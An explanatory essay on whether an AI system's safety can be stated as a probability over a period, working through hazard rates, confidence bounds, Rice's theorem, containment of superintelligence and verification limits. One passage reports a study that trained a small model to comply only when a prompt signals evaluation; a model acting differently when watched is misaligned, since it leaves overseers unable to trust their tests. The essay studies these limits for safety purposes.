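# Can an AI system's safety be guaranteed as a probability over a period of time?

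## What "95 percent aligned over ten years" asserts

In April 2023 the philosopher Forrest Landry discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast (*EP 183 Forrest Landry Part 2*, 2023). He asked whether anyone can assert that an AI system "will be at least 95% aligned over the next 10 years", and answered that in the general case nobody can assert that it will be even 10 percent aligned over ten minutes (*Transcript of EP 183*).

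An aligned system is roughly one that behaves as people intend. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, describes alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". Landry attached a number and a period to alignment and compared the result with what engineers promise about bridges and aircraft. But an engineer who gives the chance that a bridge will fall within a decade has already specified the bridge, what counts as falling, and the weather and traffic the figure allows for, whereas "95 percent aligned" leaves all such details unspecified. Before any evidence can support or count against it, it needs to be rewritten as a safety claim, which states that a named system will avoid a named harmful event with at least a stated probability over a stated period, under stated conditions.

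### The parts of the claim

It is hard to specify which system the claim covers. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which joins one or more models to other components such as content filters and user interfaces. Removing a filter therefore changes the system but not the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find little practical guidance on where to draw the boundary when one company's model is built into another's product and a third company has retrained it for its own purposes. The system may also be replaced during the ten years, and a claim about one frozen version differs greatly from a claim about whatever runs under the same product name in the tenth year.

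The claim must also specify the harmful event, and "misalignment" is too ambiguous. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a relation, so one must say what is aligned and with what. They find three ideals in the research literature: systems that reliably carry out the tasks people give them, systems that do not worsen undesirable social trends, and systems that do not pursue harmful ends of their own, such as taking control from humans. Progress on one ideal can set back another. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements improves its reliability, but may also make a system with hostile aims more capable of pursuing them. By contrast, an observer can date and count deaths, or financial losses above a stated sum. A claim about listed events gives no assurance about unlisted ones, and even a careful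 list will have gaps, since many of the catastrophic risks of advanced AI are, as *Dark Speculation* (2025) puts it, "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts".

The conditions of use cover who may use the system, for what, and in what surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with a good safety record. If human drivers grow used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the car's past accident rate may no longer hold, even though the car itself has not changed.

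The period, or horizon, can be measured in calendar time, computing steps or number of actions. The choice matters because a system that acts once a day takes about 3,650 actions in ten years, while one that acts a million times a day takes about 3.65 billion.

### Three readings of "95 percent aligned"

The percentage could be the chance that no harmful event happens in ten years, the share of the system's actions that are acceptable, or a measure of how closely the system's behaviour agrees with human aims.

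The chance of no harmful event is different from the share of actions that are acceptable. Suppose each action has a 95 percent chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that 100 actions are all acceptable is then 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of completing 100 actions without a failure, the system would need a failure rate of about one in 2,000 actions.

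The multiplication is a reasonable first approximation for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, although real actions are not independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which analyses 10,664 runs, compared several shapes for the fall in success as tasks grow longer. A geometric decline, in which each added step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success held up until some critical length and then dropped. The multiplication can also overestimate reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments in which two models did either a short task or one with twice as many steps, and compared accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, and longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest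 part of the drop. A reliability figure from short tasks may therefore be too high even before it is raised to the hundredth power.

Unacceptable actions are also not all harmful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) objects that average success rates count a harmless formatting error the same as deleting someone's files. A system that errs once in a billion actions may cause a catastrophe this year, even if one that errs once in twenty never does.

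A degree of agreement is a different kind of quantity from a probability. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on military systems, defines alignment as the degree to which a system fits its commanders' goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement. It acknowledges that deciding what is aligned enough is partly a normative judgment. The score also depends on whose aims set the standard. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) notes that a system that suits one country's cultural preferences may be misaligned with another population.

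Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, show how to keep degree and chance apart. They consider an AI that makes public decisions, such as setting tax rates, and measure its alignment by the social welfare it can expect to produce, with later welfare counting for less. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is "probably approximately aligned" if, in any given state of society, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

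expected welfare under the policy ≥ the best achievable expected welfare − ε.

Here δ is a probability and ε is the size of a shortfall in expected welfare. "95 percent aligned" could mean that δ is 0.05 or that ε is 5 percent of the range between the worst and best welfare, and a policy may do well on one and badly on the other. Because expected welfare is an average over possible futures, a policy that always falls short of the best outcome by 5 percent of the range has the same ε as one that produces the best outcome 95 times in 100 and the worst possible outcome the other five times. A reader can therefore learn little about the risk of catastrophe from ε alone.

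Landry's mention of a period and the comparison with bridges favour reading the phrase as the chance that nothing harmful happens, which is what it means in a safety claim.

### What the claim allows per year, per day and per action

The chance of getting through ten years depends on the chance of getting through each part of them. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times to failure, works with the hazard rate: the probability of the event in the next unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. If the hazard is h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the probability of reaching the end of year n without the event is

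S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

Because each factor is already conditional on survival so far, the formula does not require the years to be independent.

If the hazard h is the same every year, the probability of avoiding the harmful event for ten years is (1 − h)¹⁰. For this to equal 0.95, the hazard must be about 0.51 percent a year, or 1.4 in 100,000 a day. If the system takes a million consequential actions a day, each equally likely to cause the event, the claim allows about 1.4 failures per 100 billion actions. Landry's weaker version, 10 percent over ten minutes, allows a hazard of about 21 percent a minute. A system with about even odds of causing harm every three minutes would satisfy it.

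The ten-year claim is lax by the standards of older industries, even though the per-action figure looks strict. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The ten-year claim's hazard of 0.51 percent a year comes to nearly 600 in a billion per hour. They also cite the British nuclear regulator, which considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable; the ten-year claim would allow 51 in 10,000. The harms are different, so the comparison covers only how strict the numbers are. Developers of the most advanced AI mostly don't state such a number. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't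 give the likelihood of harm.

These calculations simplify by assuming a constant hazard. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard explains how success falls with task length in data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. In February 2026, Ord withdrew this claim in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in response to a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, and concluded that the hazard probably falls as an agent gets further into a task.

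Zhao objects that such curves cannot support that conclusion, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half of all tasks have a 50 percent chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 1 percent chance. Overall, about 25 percent of attempts fail in the first hour, 17 percent of the survivors fail in the second, and 4 percent of those still running fail in the fifth. The hazard seems to fall steeply, though no single task has become safer. Zhao proves that the usual curves, however precisely measured, are compatible even with a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can narrow the possibilities, but only with further assumptions.

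All this work concerns failure at a task, which is very different from catastrophe over a decade, but it does show how little an overall probability reveals about the probabilities that make it up. The ten-year claim fixes only the product of the ten yearly probabilities of avoiding catastrophe. A steady yearly hazard of 0.51 percent satisfies the claim, and so does a hazard that starts at 0.005 percent and roughly doubles every year, reaching about 2.5 percent in the tenth. In the first year, the system with the rising hazard would look a hundred times safer than the one with the steady hazard.

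### Bounds, estimates and confidence levels

The words "at least" make Landry's example a bound, a claim that the true probability of harm is no higher than 5 percent. An estimate is a best guess and may be too high or too low. An analyst whose best estimate is 2 percent may be unable to rule out 20 percent, in which case the analyst cannot justify a bound of 5 percent.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who want AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees, count several things as a guarantee, including a sound upper bound on the probability that a system violates a safety specification. For cases where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally, they also accept an estimate of an upper bound that converges as computing resources grow. At any given moment this estimate may still be too low, so it is a weaker guarantee than it may sound.

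A bound estimated from data comes with a second percentage, the confidence level, which is how often the statistical method would give a correct bound over repeated use. In "the probability of harm is at most 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence", the 5 describes the system and the 95 describes the method. The two numbers add up to 100 only by coincidence. Requiring 99 percent confidence from the same data would raise the bound, perhaps to 7 or 8 percent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in its own results, which "only hold with some probability". A high confidence level doesn't mean the system is safe, since a method that is right 95 times in 100 may give an upper bound of 60 percent on the probability of harm.

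### What kind of probability

Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The 5 percent that the ten-year claim allows lies between these two rates. Both rates are frequencies, which measure how often something happened among many similar cases. But an AI system goes through its ten years only once, so giving a frequency for it requires choosing a group of comparable systems whose record is relevant, and that choice takes substantial judgment.

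A probability can also be deduced from a model. If each of two safety components fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and they fail independently, then both fail together at most once in a million uses, which can be calculated without observing a million uses. But if a single power cut can disable both, they don't fail independently, and the result is wrong even though the deduction is valid. For an AI system, the model is a world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. A probability computed from it is only as accurate as that description.

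Lastly, a probability can be a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects something or how much confidence a method assigns to it. Bengio and colleagues combine degrees of belief with models. They consider several theories of the world that all fit the data, only one of which is true. If the theories' predictions of harm are averaged, the false theories may outweigh the true one. Using the highest prediction instead does not underestimate the risk, as long as the true theory is among those considered.

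The difference can decide whether a system meets the 5 percent limit. Suppose an analyst gives 60 percent credence to a theory on which the chance of harm is 1 percent, 30 percent to one on which it is 2 percent, and 10 percent to one on which it is 30 percent. The weighted average is 4.2 percent, so the system meets the limit if the claim expresses a degree of belief. But the analyst cannot flatly assert that the true chance is below 5 percent, because they think there is a one in ten chance that it is 30 percent.

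### Three senses of "unverifiable"

Critics of safety claims often call alignment unverifiable, a word that covers three obstacles. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with introducing the term in 2017 to name a limit on advanced AI. The paper uses it for two of the obstacles: that no algorithm for verifying alignment exists, and that verification would take too much computation.

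A yes-or-no question about a class of cases is decidable when one algorithm always stops with the right answer for every case. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They conclude that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every AI program, whether all its outputs would pass a given test of alignment.

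The amount of computation required is a separate obstacle, and the same paper gives a clear example. A neural network of fixed size that accepts inputs of fixed length always finishes its computation, so the question is decidable: in principle, one can try every input and check every output. But there are 2^L possible inputs of L bits. For 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a 125-character message, that number has 302 digits.

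It may also be that no available observation would settle the matter. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers hypotheses about a model that predict the same results in every test an evaluator can run and differ only outside the tests. This can happen when a model recognizes that it may be being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply perfectly when a prompt carried an explicit sign of evaluation and to behave differently without one. Tests that carry the sign can't distinguish this model from one that always complies. Faster computers and more tests of the same kind don't help, though evidence from inside the model might.

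People disagree about what anyone can assert largely because they disagree about which of these obstacles is decisive and whether it can be overcome. Landry holds that nobody can assert any bound, however weak, because, he argues, Rice's theorem rules out approximate answers as well as certain ones. A second view is that a bound can follow from a world model, backed by a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence, such as a proof, that establishes the bound within the model. A third is that one can infer the bound from tests and operating records. Jim Rutt, the host of The Jim Rutt Show, leaned this way when he proposed sending a language model a million test inputs and studying the statistics of its outputs. A fourth view is that a developer should claim safety only for a stated use and a limited term, rather than promise it unconditionally for ten years, and should renew or withdraw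 the claim as the system and its surroundings change.

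## The view that no bound can be asserted, however weak

Landry's claim that nobody can assert even 10 percent alignment over ten minutes rests on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions algorithms can answer. The theory began with the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

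Running a program shows whether it will ever stop only if it does stop. One still running after a year might stop the next day, and even tiny programs can take a very long time. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, cite busy beavers, simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The record holder with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps. The best six-state machine they knew of takes a number of steps that has more than 36,000 digits.

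The halting problem is to find one algorithm that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. If someone had one, called H, they could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong about at least one program.

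Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to safety. Given any program T, one can build a larger program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then harms people if T ever stops. The larger program is safe exactly when T never stops, so an algorithm that could judge the safety of every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For example, T might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. The larger program is then safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a universal safety checker would have to settle every conjecture of this kind.

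Rice's theorem extends the result from harm to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The proof uses the same construction. If programs that never produce output lack the property, then some other program Q has it. A program that first runs T and then behaves exactly like Q has the property if T stops and lacks it if T runs forever, so an algorithm that could detect the property in every program would again solve the halting problem. If programs that never produce output have the property, the same argument applies to its opposite.

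The theorem covers only properties of a machine's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an algorithm can easily check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, because that is a property of the description. Safety concerns what a system does, so the theorem covers it.

A superintelligent safety inspector would face the same computational limit as a human programmer. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues from physics that no machine can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. Any physical machine obeys quantum mechanics, a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly. But Fox disputes that Rice's theorem can settle, in general, whether machines have traits such as being moral or contained.

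### From Rice's theorem to ten minutes

Landry explains the theorem in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, from March 2023, using the example of a message from an alien civilisation. The message might be useful, or it might work like a computer virus and harm whoever reads it. A security analyst would want to know which before anyone opens it. But the message is in effect a program, as is the analyst's method for examining it, and no such method works for every possible message. Reading the message would settle the question, but it would also expose the reader to any harm. Similarly, people can find out what an AI system does by running it, but by then they have already taken the risk.

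Rutt concluded that nobody can be 100 percent certain of alignment. Landry replied that the theorem rules out even an approximate answer. He gave no derivation, but the theorem offers some support for this claim. At least 95 percent of outputs are acceptable for some programs but not for others, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent doesn't help, because some programs still fail to meet it, so the property is still non-trivial and the theorem still applies. The theorem stops applying only if every program meets the threshold, as with "at least 0 percent".

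Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, however long that takes. Landry extended it to a period of ten minutes without giving the further argument this requires. He also described AI systems as in a sense chaotic, and said that people have no information at all about the systems' internal state at an arbitrary future time.

### Five abilities that safety requires

Landry does not rely on Rice's theorem alone. He argues that ensuring safety takes five abilities, and that the lack of any one of them would be enough to defeat the effort:

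1. Knowing the inputs. Nobody can always know, completely and accurately, what a system will receive. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the input to a superintelligence may be as complex as the state of the world.
2. Modelling the system. Landry says that people have no model of an AI's inner workings comparable to an engineer's model of a bridge.
3. Predicting the outputs. For an arbitrary program, no general method can do this without running the program.
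4. Assessing the outputs. Someone must compare the predicted behaviour with a standard of safety, which Landry thinks people can do only weakly. If an algorithm does the comparing, Rice's theorem applies.
5. Constraining the system. Someone must block dangerous inputs or outputs before they do harm. Landry expects humans to drop out of this role over time, and argues that machines cannot replace them as overseers, again because of Rice's theorem.

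He calls the impossibility over-determined, meaning that several independent arguments lead to it. He cites mathematical limits and physical ones, such as quantum uncertainty. In the interviews he names these limits without working through a proof for each ability.

A supporter of Landry develops the point about modelling in *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, an online forum discussion. The supporter argues that working out the side effects of one piece of an AI's code takes many other pieces of code, whose own side effects need still more code to track. Checking also takes time, during which the effects of a faulty piece may spread beyond anyone's control. The discussion also includes a remark that Landry's answers on Rice's theorem need more explanation.

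Landry argues both that no approximation exists and that the available approximations are too poor, two claims that are easy to confuse. He concedes that people can know a system's inputs and likely behaviour approximately, but argues that all five abilities must reach a standard like the one the Federal Aviation Administration sets for aircraft. A theorem might establish the first claim, but the second depends on how accurate the approximations are and how much risk people will accept.

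Landry also holds that general AI is guaranteed to become misaligned in the long run. He argues that machines do best in conditions hostile to life, such as the high temperatures needed to make their parts, and that self-reproducing technology will gradually create those conditions across the planet. This prediction cannot come from Rice's theorem, which does not show that any particular system is safe or unsafe. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict what such systems will do.

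### Rutt's bridge and his million probes

Rutt, who had taken some civil engineering courses, objected that nobody can guarantee a bridge's safety either. No engineer designs for a magnitude 11 earthquake directly underneath or a 500 mph wind, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart because of an unexpected resonance. Engineers reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to build. Rutt concluded that Rice's theorem was not particularly relevant, because AI safety is also an engineering problem.

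Landry answered that engineers can do this because they have equations for the stresses and forces in a bridge, and because the real bridge behaves much as the equations predict. He compared analyzing a bridge to adding up an infinite sum that converges, and analyzing an AI system to adding up one that doesn't. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … gets closer to 1 with every term, so someone who stops early still has a good estimate. The sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … keeps alternating between 1 and 0, however many terms are added. Landry thinks further analysis of an AI system doesn't narrow the answer the way it does for a bridge.

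The comparison with a non-converging sum explains Landry's view but does not establish it. The comparison would hold only if estimates for a given AI system failed to improve with more work. Rice's theorem shows only that no single method answers correctly for every program.

Rutt's other proposal, to send a language model a million test inputs, doesn't require an account of how the system works inside. He thought the language models of early 2023 suited it well because they had no memory and passed each input through the network in essentially one direction. Some image generators even let the user fix a seed number, so the same request always gives the same picture.

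Landry accepted much of this, agreeing that testers can describe the outputs reasonably well for a known range of inputs. The problem arises when outputs influence later inputs. For example, people publish articles online about what ChatGPT wrote, and the next version trains on them. That loop is slow, but Landry pointed out that Google's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on its own games within days. Once such a loop exists, testers no longer know what range of inputs to sample, or even which features of the behaviour to measure. The system may settle into a stable pattern that no test anticipated, and that pattern may be catastrophic.

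This is a better argument against Rutt's proposal than Rice's theorem, because it describes a specific way test statistics can mislead. It has also become more pressing since 2023, because an AI agent working through a long task reads the results of its own earlier actions at every step. The loop Landry described between one version and the next now also runs within a single task. But the argument applies only to the extent that the feedback changes the inputs, which people can measure.

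### What the published versions prove

Researchers have published several arguments similar to Landry's, with explicit assumptions. They mostly reach narrower conclusions.

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether anyone could contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They divide containment into deciding whether running a program on a given input would harm humans, and blocking the program if it would. They assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine, receive any input such a machine could, and perform at least one harmful act. Under these assumptions, it could be given instructions to simulate a particular Turing machine and harm people only if that machine stops. No single algorithm can determine whether every Turing machine stops, so none can solve every instance of the containment problem.

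They do not share Landry's view of approximation. They write that researchers make progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, so a containment method would at best have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Their limit applies to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk at all, whereas a claim of 95 percent safety allows a risk of 5 percent. They also note that people use their phones with confidence, though nobody has proved that opening a smartphone application won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. They think it is not obvious whether such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

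The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). Mathematicians and programmers need a verifier to check their work, such as a colleague, a research community or a piece of software. The verifier may also contain errors, so another verifier has to check it, and so on without end. A verifier that checks itself doesn't solve the problem, since an error could cause it to report that it is correct. Yampolskiy argues that AI systems are also unverifiable because they can act as verifiers.

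The regress is real, but it applies to every proof and every program, including those that people rely on in aircraft. Yampolskiy likewise concludes that more checking raises the probability of correctness but never brings it to 100 percent. He writes that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", which is close to what Rutt said about bridges. He goes further by suggesting that more capable systems are harder to predict, control or verify, but he supports this with an analogy to paired limits in physics and logic, not a proof. He ends by saying that his own argument is also unverifiable, though probably correct.

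### A trilemma for certificates

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for judging whether systems are aligned can be sound, complete and tractable if alignment must hold over an unlimited range of inputs. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete procedure never rejects an aligned one. A procedure is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

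Part of the argument concerns computation. For ordinary feedforward neural networks, which have no loops, a sound and complete verification procedure has to solve an NP-hard problem, so it cannot be tractable unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. For systems that can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure, however much time is available. Agarwal notes that deployed language models fall outside the theorem's strict scope because they have finite numerical precision and a fixed limit on how much text they can process at once. For these models, the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

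Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of tests there are two systems, one aligned and one not, that respond identically to all of them. A fast procedure has time for only finitely many tests, so it must give both systems the same verdict. If it is sound, it must therefore reject the aligned system too.

In a worked example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above its cut-off, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of the range, so its cut-off must be no higher than 0.05. A system with a cut-off of 0.04 is aligned and one with a cut-off of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so tests elsewhere cannot tell them apart. Any n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems falls in the middle of that gap, a sound procedure must reject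 every aligned system whose cut-off lies in the gap.

In the example, weak claims are much easier to establish than exact ones. Suppose a tester tries the single input 0.9 and the system outputs 1. Its cut-off must then be below 0.9, so it outputs 1 on more than 10 percent of the range. This one test establishes the kind of weak bound that Landry says nobody can assert. It does so only because the tester knows that every system in the example has a single cut-off, and real neural networks are not that simple. The proof also covers only procedures that judge a system by its outputs, so it doesn't apply to a procedure that could read the cut-off directly, which would need no tests.

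Agarwal adds an experiment with a network of 32 hidden units, trained to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. Interval bound propagation, a fast and sound method that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output, certified up to 49 percent of the region but was inconclusive for areas of 64 percent or more. Exact solvers can handle a network this small, so the result illustrates the precision lost by using a fast method, not a limit on what anyone could know.

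Any two of the three qualities are compatible. Exact solvers are sound and complete for networks of moderate size, but slow. Faster methods can certify behaviour over a limited range of inputs. A tester can also give up strict soundness and accept a small probability of certifying a misaligned system. Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations in this last group, and argues that in practice nobody can check how small that probability is, because nobody has a true measure of alignment to check it against. The trilemma thus rules out a fast and infallible certificate for all inputs, but it does not rule out statistical bounds.

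### Systems that rewrite themselves

An algorithm can in principle decide whether a finite machine that always stops, such as a neural network of fixed size, is safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any one fixed machine but argues that it gives little assurance, because an AI that modifies itself may enter configurations nobody has checked. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can extend the check of a single machine to a guarantee covering every finite configuration.

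The paper also applies Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite their own code. Let x be a program and Φ(x) the program it becomes after one rewrite. The rewrite preserves x's status if Φ(x) is safe exactly when x is. Suppose that the effect of a rewrite depends only on what the program computes, and that the rewrite preserves the status of some programs but makes at least one safe program unsafe. Preserving status is then a non-trivial property of what programs compute, so no algorithm can decide it for every program. Developers can check the new version after each rewrite, but if the system keeps running, it acts without a valid certificate until the check is finished.

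Gumbau Mezquita argues that having another AI supervise the system does not remove the problem. A supervisor that can inspect only part of the system's behaviour will miss violations in the rest, and one powerful enough to represent all of it is itself a general, self-modifying system that needs verifying too. This is Yampolskiy's regress with AI systems as the verifiers.

Gumbau Mezquita uses the same reasoning to argue against the statistics that Rutt proposed. Suppose testers check a system on inputs 0 to t at stage t, adding one input at each stage. The system behaves correctly on every input tested so far and wrongly on all later ones, and at each stage it rewrites itself to handle the new input correctly. It passes every test but is unsafe at every stage. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that such a system is unlikely to arise by accident. The example shows that it is logically possible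 for a system with a perfect test record to fail, but it doesn't give the probability of failure.

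## Whether the theorems cover probabilities and deadlines

Landry's step from "nobody can be certain" to "nobody can assert even a weak bound" is large, and whether it is valid depends mainly on whether the safety claim has a deadline.

### Weak bounds with no deadline

Under a safety claim with no end date, a system is safe only if it never causes the harmful event. Alfonseca and colleagues used a program that harms people if an inner program ever stops. The program involves no chance, so its probability of harm is either 0 or 1.

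No algorithm can always tell programs with at most a 5 percent chance of causing harm from programs with at least a 95 percent chance, even if it may give any answer for programs in between. This task is much easier than certifying safety, but an algorithm that could do it would solve the halting problem, because the program above has a probability of harm of 1 if its inner program stops and 0 if it never does. The same argument applies to limits of 1 and 99 percent, or 49 and 51, since 0 and 1 lie on opposite sides of every such gap. Landry is therefore right that, for arbitrary programs over unlimited time, approximate answers are as impossible to compute as exact ones.

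Allowing the algorithm to make occasional mistakes doesn't help either. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a checker that flips coins and gives the right verdict with probability at least two thirds on every program. Someone could trace all of the checker's possible coin flips one step at a time, adding up the probability of each verdict. The total for the right verdict would eventually pass one half, and the total for the wrong one could never exceed one third. Reporting whichever verdict passed one half would give a checker that is always right, which is impossible.

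People can still hold reasonable beliefs about whether such programs are safe. One of Pérez-Acle's examples performs a forbidden act if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved the conjecture when the paper appeared, but computer searches have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps without a violation, while a similar program that looks for a square number of at least one million broke the rule at step 1,001. A mathematician who is 99 percent sure of Goldbach's conjecture can be 99 percent sure that the first program is safe. That figure is a degree of belief, and the program's own probability of harm is still 0 or 1. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that determines which it is for every program, but it doesn't rule out well-supported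 beliefs about a particular one.

Pérez-Acle's paper describes a gatekeeper who must decide, from the code alone, whether to run the programs that an AI assistant writes. If the rule is never to perform a forbidden act, the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the act occurs, but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. A rule that the program must eventually answer every request is harder to check, because no procedure can confirm every case of compliance or every violation. A program that has not answered yet may just be slow. A safety claim avoids this extra difficulty by naming an event that must not happen. A claim that a system is aligned, in the sense of doing what people intend, does not avoid it, because the claim also covers things the system must eventually do.

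### Why upper bounds are harder to confirm than lower ones

Logicians rank such questions in the arithmetical hierarchy, roughly by how many nested unlimited searches an answer would require. Decidable questions are at the bottom. "Does this program ever stop?" is on the first level because answering it requires one unlimited search through the program's steps. The search ends if the program stops and continues forever if it doesn't.

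The question "Is this program safe forever?" is also on the first level, but with yes and no reversed, because a search can end only by finding a violation. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) takes its title from this difference. In logic, Σ₁ means claims that something happens at some step, and Π₁ means claims that something holds at every step.

A typical question on the second level is whether a program runs forever on at least one possible input. Answering it involves an unlimited search through the inputs and another unlimited search to test each one, because nobody can confirm by waiting that a program will never stop. Even a hypothetical device that answered every halting question correctly could not decide every question on this level.

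In *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, Kaminski and Katoen (2015) place questions about probabilistic programs, which flip coins as they run, in the hierarchy. They study a program's expected outcome, the average final value of one of its variables. If a program sets the variable to 1 and stops when it causes harm, and otherwise leaves it at 0, the expected outcome is the probability of harm.

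A lower bound on this probability is fairly easy to confirm. An analyst follows every possible sequence of coin flips for one step, then two, then three, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that have ended in harm. The total can never fall, so if it passes 5 percent after a million steps, the true probability is above 5 percent. But if the total is 2 percent after a million steps, it may still climb to 80 percent. Running a program for longer can therefore show that it is too dangerous, but a safety claim needs an upper bound, which longer runs alone cannot provide.

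Kaminski and Katoen prove that some upper bounds are strictly harder to decide than the halting problem. One of their constructions starts with any ordinary program Q and a numbered list of its possible inputs. A new program flips a coin until it gets heads, which selects the first input with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. It then runs Q on the selected input. Suppose the new program causes harm exactly when Q stops. Its chance of causing harm is 100 percent if Q stops on every input, and lower if Q runs forever on even one. If Q runs forever only on the twentieth input, the chance falls short of 100 percent by about one in a million. A general method for deciding whether the chance of harm is below 100 percent, the weakest useful upper bound, would therefore also decide whether Q runs forever on some input, which is a second-level question.

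The extra difficulty comes from the words "less than". The claim that the chance of harm is at most 5 percent is on the first level, because following the program for long enough will refute the claim if it is false. It differs from the claim that the chance is less than 5 percent only when the true chance is exactly 5 percent, and no general method can confirm either claim.

One can still prove an upper bound on the chance that a particular program ever reaches a harmful state, even if the program runs forever. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) gives a rule for doing so. The analyst looks for a way to score the program's states so that no score is negative, every harmful state scores at least 1, and the score never rises on average from one step to the next. The starting state's score is then an upper bound on the chance of reaching a harmful state. If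 the chance were higher, the harmful runs alone would push the average score above its starting value.

For example, suppose a program has a safety margin of 5 units. At each step it loses a unit with probability 1/3 and gains one with probability 2/3, and it causes harm if the margin reaches zero. Let the score be 1/2 to the power of the margin, so the score starts at 1/32. After one step it is 1/16 with probability 1/3 and 1/64 with probability 2/3, which averages 1/32. The average likewise stays the same after a step from any other margin above zero. Since the score is 1 when the margin is zero, the chance that this program ever causes harm is at most 1/32, or about 3.1 percent, over ten years or any other period. The theorems rule out a single method that would confirm such a bound for every program that satisfies it.

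### What a deadline changes

Landry's own examples had deadlines of ten years and ten minutes. Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to claims with deadlines, because whether a program causes harm within ten minutes depends on how fast it runs as well as on what it computes.

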